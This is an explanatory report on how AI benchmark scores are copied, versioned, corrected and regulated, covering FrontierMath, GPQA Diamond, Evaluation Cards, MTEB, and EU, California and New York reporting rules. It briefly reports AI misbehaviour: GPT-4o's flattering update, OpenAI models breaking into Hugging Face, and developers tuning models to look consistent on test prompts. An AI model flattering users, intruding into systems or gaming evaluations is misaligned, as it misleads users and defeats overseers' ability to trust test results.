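Tech Jack Solutions was right to tell readers that it could not confirm whether Epoch AI or OpenAI had run the test, and to advise them to check before using the figure to choose a model.

The misleading copy of GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% is in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, although the site keeps better records than most. Nearly every row lists the effort setting, the test version, the tester and the matching row in Epoch AI's data file. The 39.6% row has none of these, but it is ranked eleventh among version 2 scores, just above Kimi K3 at 39.0%. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of 48 problems on the faulty test, while Kimi K3 solved 16 of 41 on the repaired version 2. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 73% on version 2, and the Pro model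 would rank eighth if it did as well.

In June, an aggregator had some excuse for still showing 39.6%, because it had no version 2 score to replace it with. The first version 2 scores covered only some models, with the GPT Pro models to follow, according to Epoch AI's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But the aggregator could still have labelled the score "version 1" or moved it to a separate list.

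OpenAI had less reason to change its page, which records what the company reported in April. The figure is still correct for version 1. A short note naming the version would have been enough, and the page already opens with a dated note about the model's availability.

The number of problems in each version of FrontierMath can sometimes show which version a score belongs to. On 41 problems, 16 correct answers give 39.0% and 17 give 41.5%, so neither 39.6% nor the rounded 40% is possible. LLM Reference lists Gemini 4 Argon at 78.0% on version 2 but cites a data file without "v2" in its name. The same check confirms the version label, because 78.0% is 32 of 41 and no whole number out of 48 gives it. Two other rows list Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0% and GPT-6 Sol at 90.0%, but the nearest possible scores on 41 problems are 95.1% and 90.2%. Either somebody rounded them to whole percentages or one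 problem went unscored, leaving 40. This check works only for small tests with a known number of questions, and it can't recover the settings.

An outdated description is not always a mistake, because archives keep old text as it was. An archived page from Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts and data for a general audience, describes FrontierMath as having 350 problems, the size of version 1. The copy dates from August 2026, but the text may be older. Readers need the date to tell whether a description is outdated because it was archived or because nobody updated it.

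### How comparable developers' own figures are

Copying would do less damage if developers all reported the same tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

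Where two announcements overlap, these figures probably overstate how much they have in common, because Baack and colleagues usually counted variants of a metric as the same benchmark. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, changes its questions over time, and when a developer didn't date its score, the researchers inferred the edition from the model's release date and the footnotes. But they left out system cards, which usually contain many more results, so the full documents may overlap more than the announcements do.

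They also found that criticism of a test isn't copied with its scores. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements' mentions of the exam came after that report.

Epoch AI checked developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond against its own runs, using the best model from each of eight developers for which it had a result.

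| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
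| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error and found none statistically significant. This is good evidence that the developers did not invent these scores or inflate them heavily, for example by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

The test can't rule out modest inflation. A difference had to reach 1.96 standard errors to count, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer who added three points would have passed. Developers reported seven of the scores themselves, while Mistral's came from an outside tester. Six of those seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess across the seven is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about one point. That could easily be luck, since at least six of seven scores would be higher about 6% of the time if higher and lower were equally likely. The test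 is also lenient because much of the standard error allows for a different draw of questions, and both sides presumably used the same ones. Comparing answers question by question would detect smaller differences, but it would require the developers' stored answers.

The choice of benchmark matters more. A multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond needs no elaborate harness, so two testers have little to do differently. The result can't be applied to agent tests, where the harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points. Llama 4 Maverick passes Epoch AI's check comfortably, but its well-known Arena score came from a version that Meta never released.

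### What Evaluation Cards can record

Evaluation Cards put scores from different publishers side by side and flag what is missing. The June 2026 edition covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of the scores come from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection of results contributed by volunteers or gathered by software from leaderboards and testing tools. The benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to summarise papers and data pages and then checks the summary against them.

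The project has a long checklist of what a good report should contain, based on a review of 52 papers, but the working database has far fewer fields. The checklist and the database differ most on the information that would have helped in the cases of OpenAI's o3 and Llama 4.

| Information | What the checklist asks | What the database has |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release versions | Did the developer test other versions without reporting them? Did the results come from the released model? | No separate field |
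| Run dates | When did the tester run the evaluation, and who received the results at each stage? | Optional. Only the date on which somebody created the record is required |
| Unreported results | Did legal or strategic limits keep results from publication? | No field |
| Later corrections | How can the publisher correct the report? | A voluntary status such as "superseded", which nobody has filled in |

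Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out most of the process questions because they fill the cards from published material, which doesn't include unreported tests. For example, the cards could not have shown the 27 private variants Meta tested on Arena.

Their main finding about missing settings covers only a few fields. For an ordinary test, they check only for the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, and the limit on answer length. For agent tests, they also check for the harness, a plan and the limits on the agent, and the last two were missing from every result. A field counts as missing if it is absent from the database, even if the developer published it in a footnote that the software didn't read. This may partly explain the zero for developers' own reports.

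The median benchmark has only 10.7% of the desired documentation, or 3 of 28 fields, mostly because software has written cards for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation is 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the rest. The low median is therefore weak evidence of how well the benchmarks' makers documented them.

More worryingly, scores from different organisations often disagree. They could be compared in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (51.9%) they differed by more than 5% of the scale. Readers usually have nothing to compare, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Some of the disagreements may come from comparing different models. Reuel and colleagues cite Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8% on the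 same knowledge test. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may not be for the same model.

The hard part of building such a database is matching names. For the same model, one source writes "gpt-4", another "OpenAI GPT-4" and a third the name of the dated snapshot. In a sample of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. It can keep a version number that is part of the name, but it can't restore one that an earlier source left out, so a FrontierMath score without a version would end up beside version 2 scores in this database too.

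### STREAM and Audit Cards

Two proposals from 2025 cover information that a database of scores lacks. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It is meant to help developers write system cards and help outsiders judge whether those cards have enough detail. Audit Cards, by Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper, describe the circumstances of an audit, such as who the auditors were, their conflicts of interest and how much access the developer gave them.

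STREAM and audit cards would give readers different information about the same result. If a system card reports that a model failed a virology test, STREAM should help a reader find out how the testers ran and graded the test. An audit card should show whether the testers could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and whether the developer could edit their conclusions.

Neither works as a shared, continuously updated record. Reuel and colleagues class both as partial reporting frameworks without a database of runs, and they describe Audit Cards as a system that still has to be implemented. Reuel helped write Audit Cards, so she has no obvious reason to play down its adoption. Developers may still consult either document when they write a report, and a survey of software would miss that use.

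### MTEB's separate version numbers

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) has used detailed version records daily for years. It tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. According to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark tracks four things separately.

| Part | What its version fixes | Example of a reason to change it |
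|---|---|---|
| Task | The way of testing | A better method of choosing the sample |
| Dataset | The exact texts and labels | Mislabelled or duplicate examples |
| Model | The weights, or the version behind an API | A new release |
| Code | The software that runs the test | A repaired fault |

Each result is stored with the versions of MTEB, the dataset and the model, so a reader can see which of them changed when a score changes. A single version number for the whole benchmark would not distinguish a corrected label from a new way of testing. The records are least reliable for closed models, because the maintainers have to trust that the company's API still serves the same version.

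MTEB's leaderboard used to copy scores that developers had entered in their own model cards. The maintainers replaced this with a central collection, where anyone can submit results and others can publicly question them before they are added. Reproducing the old scores was laborious because some models expect the word "query:" in front of a search, some need different instructions for each kind of task, and others encode text in two stages. Models from the BGE family scored far below their published results until MTEB's software could add the right prefix, a gap that a record of version numbers alone would not have explained.

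The maintainers also learned that a record can punish honesty. They asked developers which of the benchmark's datasets a model had trained on, and calculated

$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where n_train is the number of datasets used in training and n_total the number in the benchmark. A model that had trained on 2 of 40 would get 95%. At first the leaderboard displayed only models with 100% and models whose training data was unknown. A developer who admitted to one dataset disappeared from view, while one who disclosed nothing stayed. After complaints, the maintainers kept the score but stopped using it as a strict filter.

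More than 170 people have contributed to MTEB, but its maintainers sometimes broke compatibility in releases numbered as small updates, which annoyed the developers who relied on them. The documentation also fell behind the code. The maintainers have since put more effort into keeping old versions working.

### A sample record for GPT-5 Pro

A provenance record for a single score needs far less than the whole checklist. The example follows GPT-5 Pro's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 through two replacements. The first result comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the re-marked result from Epoch AI's changelog for version 1, and the latest from LLM Reference's copy of Epoch AI's data. The record numbers are invented.

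| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 7 of 48 (14.6%), inferred | 8 of 41 (19.5%) |
| Snapshot | Probably gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06 | As record 1 | gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06 |
| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Not stated | High |
| Test version | Version 1, private problems | Version 1, release 1.1.4 | Version 2, private problems |
| Harness | Epoch AI's usual one, with a limit of about 100,000 tokens | As record 1, unless re-run | Epoch AI's, limit not stated |
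| Tester | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Date of run | October 2025, inferred | As record 1, re-marked by 23 January 2026 | Started 12 June 2026 |
| Reason for replacement | – | Faulty grader on one problem | Repaired test |
| Developer's access to the problems | OpenAI had 28 of the 48 | As record 1 | Not stated |
| Replaced by | Record 2 | Record 3 | None by 30 October 2026 |

The score of seven in Record 2 is correct only if GPT-5 Pro's score was still six when Epoch AI credited it with one more problem in January. If GPT-5 Pro was among the models re-run with ten times as many tokens in November 2025, there should be another record between those two scores. Anyone filling in the table months later has to piece it together from an article, a changelog and an aggregator, whereas Epoch AI could have exported most of it when each run finished.

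The last row supplies information that the copies of GPT-5.5 Pro's score lacked. An aggregator that had stored record 1's ID with the 12.5% score could check every night for a replacement, follow the chain to record 3, and update its table or mark the old score. The old records should stay online because a 2025 paper that quotes 12.5% is still quoting a real result.

The fields also need exact definitions. LLM Reference's "observed" date matches the start of the run for most models. For GPT-5 Pro, however, it is 17 October, the day the site retrieved the data, so a reader could mistake the result of a June run for an October one.

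### Private questions, dangerous details and upkeep

A maintainer worried about exposing private questions can still publish records like these, because a record has to identify the questions but doesn't have to print them. Epoch AI already gives its private sets dated names, and a hash of the file could show that two runs used the same set. These dates need care even at the source, since Epoch AI's page for version 1 gives the private Tier 4 set two different dates, in February and July 2025. Privacy is a bigger obstacle to checking the answers, because outsiders can't look for mistakes in a private answer key even with a complete record.

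A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen might teach somebody else to do the same, and the questions themselves may be hazardous. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts and the methods used to get past refusals, but not the model snapshot, the date, the number of questions or the identity of the grader. The record can mark a field as withheld and give the reason, so that readers don't assume it was left out through carelessness. An outside evaluator can see the withheld material under controlled access.

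The labour is the most serious obstacle. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have seldom adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. Their software rebuilds the whole database in under 20 minutes, but people still have to resolve the names it can't match, and volunteers run the project. If fewer than two active maintainers remain, the project will be limited to security and correctness fixes until more join. Experience with MTEB suggests that the work continues after the system is built, because every new kind of model brings settings that nobody had planned for.

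Most of that work goes into reconstructing or accommodating information after the fact. Testing software already has the snapshot, settings and date in memory while a test is running, so saving ten fields then takes almost no effort. The remaining work is adding a link to the new record when someone later revises a score. Epoch AI, METR and Anthropic already write changelog entries for many of their revisions, and adding the link would take perhaps a minute more for each.

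A fuller record could also create false confidence, because a complete record can still describe a badly designed test. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, so they assign no grades.

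## Laws and standards on updating evaluation reports

Developers keep most records of their evaluations by choice, but laws now require some of them. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their rules on test results mainly concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer that corrects a coding score in a launch post usually has no duty under these laws to tell anyone.

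| Document | What triggers an update | Deadline | Who receives it | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | A relevant change in its contents, including a new version of the model | None stated | The EU's AI Office on request, and businesses that build on the model | Encouraged, not required |
| EU safety report | Something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. For a company's most capable models, also every six months, with exceptions | Before release for a deliberate change, otherwise a "reasonable" time | The AI Office | A summary, if assessing or reducing the risks requires it |
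| EU safety framework | The framework is out of date, with a review at least once a year | "Without undue delay" after a review | The AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |
| California transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | Everyone | Yes |
| California safety framework | A material modification | 30 days | Everyone | Yes |

The EU rows describe the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the Act. New York's rules will match those in the two California rows.

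### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many tasks, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

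A company can withdraw from the Code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but it must still obey the Act.

The *Transparency Chapter* of the European Commission's Code covers the basic documentation of every general-purpose model except some open-source ones. Signatories must keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. If a model was released in September 2026, the company could delete all of them in September 2036, including a version it had replaced a month before.

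The AI Office sees the documentation only if it asks, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. Businesses that build on the model get the parts of the current version meant for them. If they need more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, the model's provider normally has 14 days to supply it. The chapter doesn't give them a right to earlier versions, so a customer who wants to know what changed should save each version.

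The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers evaluation results, but only for models with "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, the scoring method, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the system prompt. It must also describe the differences between versions of the model. An outsider could use this information to trace many scores, but only the AI Office is sure to receive it.

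The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" its case for acceptable risk. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation, a serious incident, and evidence that an evaluation was a poor guide to real behaviour. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish updating the report before customers get the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so.

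Once the company has approved an update internally, it has five business days to send the update to the AI Office. It can delay this by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company decides when to approve the update, and therefore when the five days start, which makes the limit less strict.

Companies must also send a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is no riskier than a model already assessed. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that a draft of the Code would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation" by requiring assessments of safety frameworks every six months.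 The final Code requires those assessments every 12 months.

Every update to a Model Report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. This is close to what Vincent Sunn Chen wanted after OpenAI revised its scores for GPT-6 Astra, except that the public may never see the changelog. A company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive details.

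A signatory must keep detailed records of its risk evaluations up to date and retain them for at least ten years after release. Unlike the rule for basic documentation, this rule doesn't expressly cover earlier versions. A company might therefore argue that it can overwrite an old score as long as it keeps the new one, although the AI Office could read the rule more strictly.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission has since opened a complaints channel for the public, another for businesses that receive inadequate documentation, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

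### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

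A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require the developer to name the model snapshot, the test version or the settings behind a result. It also doesn't require the developer to publish a changelog when it revises the card, or to keep the original card online. Anthropic's lists of corrections therefore go further than the law requires.

The rules are stricter for safety frameworks, in which large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

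SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Smaller developers also have duties under the law, but only large developers can be fined under it for violations.

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's requirements for transparency reports and frameworks are nearly identical to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, a phrase that California's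 law doesn't include. New York bans misleading statements in the same way as California, but its penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

New York's law will also create an office that can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. For example, the office might be able to require changelogs for evaluation results without a new law.

Both state laws face some legal uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal either law by itself.

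### What NIST asks testers to record

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, draft guidance on benchmark tests. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

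The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to the NIST draft for the additional detail that agent tests need on harness design, the set-up of the isolated test environment and agent reliability.

A companion document, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a family that includes the Rasch model, to results from 22 AI models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. In many cases, this approach estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current methods did.

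SB 53 could give the guidance some legal force. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they take national standards into account. If a developer's framework said that it follows AI 800-2 and the developer then didn't, it could face a penalty for breaching the framework.

### A corrected score, a new filter and a retrained model

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU's Code and its model is powerful enough to fall under California's rules. The developer reports that the model scored 40% on a virology test, below a danger threshold of 50%, and then discovers that the test's answer key is faulty.

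If the corrected score is 43%, the developer must update its evaluation records under the Code, but it probably doesn't have to update the Model Report. If the corrected score is 55%, the case for acceptable risk loses important support, and the developer must update the Model Report. A score of 49% is harder to judge. It is still below the threshold, but the Code also requires a safety margin, and the developer has to decide whether losing most of that margin is "material".

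California's law doesn't require a new transparency report for any of these corrections, because the developer hasn't released a new or modified model. Leaving a score of 40% online after learning that the true score is 55% might violate the law's ban on misleading statements. The developer made the original statement in good faith, though, so a court would have to decide whether keeping it online counts as making it again.

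If the test had been about coding or mathematics, neither set of rules would normally apply to the correction. They probably do not apply to OpenAI's temporary changes to Astra's hallucination rate either, although ordinary laws on misleading advertising may cover such figures.

Next, suppose the developer keeps the model's name but adds a filter that blocks more questions about pathogens. Under the Code, the developer must update its description of the safety measures. A stricter filter strengthens the case that the risk is acceptable, so it would not usually require an immediate update to the Model Report. A looser filter might require one, which the developer would have to finish before customers got the change.

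In California, a developer that adds a filter to a model must publish a new report only if the result is a "substantially modified version" of the model. The law doesn't define the phrase, and it is unclear whether a separate filter is part of the model. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial, so each company largely writes its own definition. It can be penalised for not following that definition.

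Retraining that greatly increases a model's abilities is the easiest change to classify. The developer would need a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report before release in the EU, and a transparency report in California. Smaller changes are harder to classify. For example, OpenAI's standard tests missed the sycophancy that its April 2025 update gave GPT-4o. Under the Code, a change in a model's tendencies matters if it materially undermines the case for acceptable risk. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it is far from clear that flattery would qualify.

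The Code has a simpler route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher, "within a negligible margin of error". This condition is hard to apply because scores vary by chance. If two models are equally capable and the new one has an even chance of scoring higher on each of ten independent tests, it will score no higher on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends largely on how large a difference counts as negligible. Companies may also disregard small gains in ability if they cause no "material" increase in risk, but "material" is undefined.

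### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each tied to a duty under the EU's rules.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a new legal classification |
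| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set distance from earlier ones | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, information retrieval, routing, tools, computation limits or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

Under the component trigger, the developer would have to disclose the new filter whether it was stricter or looser. The trigger would also have covered the three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026.

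A retrained model would activate the capability or drift trigger if its behaviour changed enough, but the list of components doesn't include the model's weights. A developer would therefore have to disclose a one-word edit to the system prompt, but could retrain the model without disclosing it if the effects stayed below both thresholds. Adding weights to the list would close this gap. The corrected virology score wouldn't activate any trigger because the system hasn't changed, so corrections would need a separate rule.

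Abraham and Bucknall do not set exact thresholds, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgements about which behaviours matter. Low thresholds would cause false alarms. Scores on GPQA Diamond can vary by several points between identical runs, so a two-point threshold could require a full re-evaluation of an unchanged model.

High thresholds for re-evaluation could let small changes add up. Suppose the threshold is three points and a developer makes five updates that each raise a score by two. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, the score rises by ten points without a re-evaluation. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent this.

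Companies could also tune a model to behave consistently on the test prompts while its behavior on other prompts changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but they expect this would only reduce gaming. They also note that the proposal suits hosted services better than downloadable models, which anyone can modify after release.

Besides the cost and the loss of flexibility, developers would probably object to the delay. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk. DeepSeek released two upgrades to deepseek-chat a week apart in September 2025, which would be impossible if each needed a full re-evaluation first. Delay is a serious objection to a low capability threshold. It is a weak objection to the component trigger because a company knows when it edits a prompt or filter and can log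 the change the same day.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to report and re-evaluate certain changes. They claim only that such rules can work in industries where technology keeps changing, not that AI poses the same risks.

### Contracts that restrict outside testing

An outsider can check a company's disclosures only if its terms of service allow testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six developers that restrict testing, but only Cohere bans benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. These clauses may not apply to a university researcher who is only measuring a model's accuracy, and independent testers regularly publish scores for these companies' models. Six is therefore the number of developers that might have grounds to object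 to testing, not the number that forbid it in practice.

The risk is still real, particularly for competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Hosts can also impose restrictions. Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The non-commercial condition could exclude Artificial Analysis and Arena, which are among the most widely used sources of independent scores. Testers would also have to wait until after the test to notify the provider, so that it couldn't give their prompts special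 treatment.

The EU's Code already protects some independent evaluators. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable released versions, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A signatory normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A safe harbour in law could extend similar protection to testers who use an ordinary customer account.

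The position paper in the German lobbying register called the draft Code's requirements for evaluator access excessive. It argued that companies normally give access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Its post *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with each organization working within an agreed scope.

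Assessors inside a company could check things that customers can't. With access to the evaluation logs, they could find out whether a published score was the best of several runs, which snapshot produced the score and why somebody later changed it. With access to the systems that serve customers, they could also compare the deployed weights, prompts and filters with the ones tested. METR's broad access at Anthropic seems well suited to these checks. At OpenAI, whether an assessor could make them depends on whether its scope includes these records, since a group asked to study one type of risk may have no reason to see them. Assessors would also need to repeat the checks whenever the company changed the service.

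Anthropic and OpenAI keep some control over what the public learns from outside evaluators. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even a small redaction can matter, such as one that removes a snapshot's name or the date of a run. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its required reports must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. That rule covers documents the developer publishes to comply with the law, so it may not cover an assessor's separate report. Assessors could ask for the same terms in their contracts.
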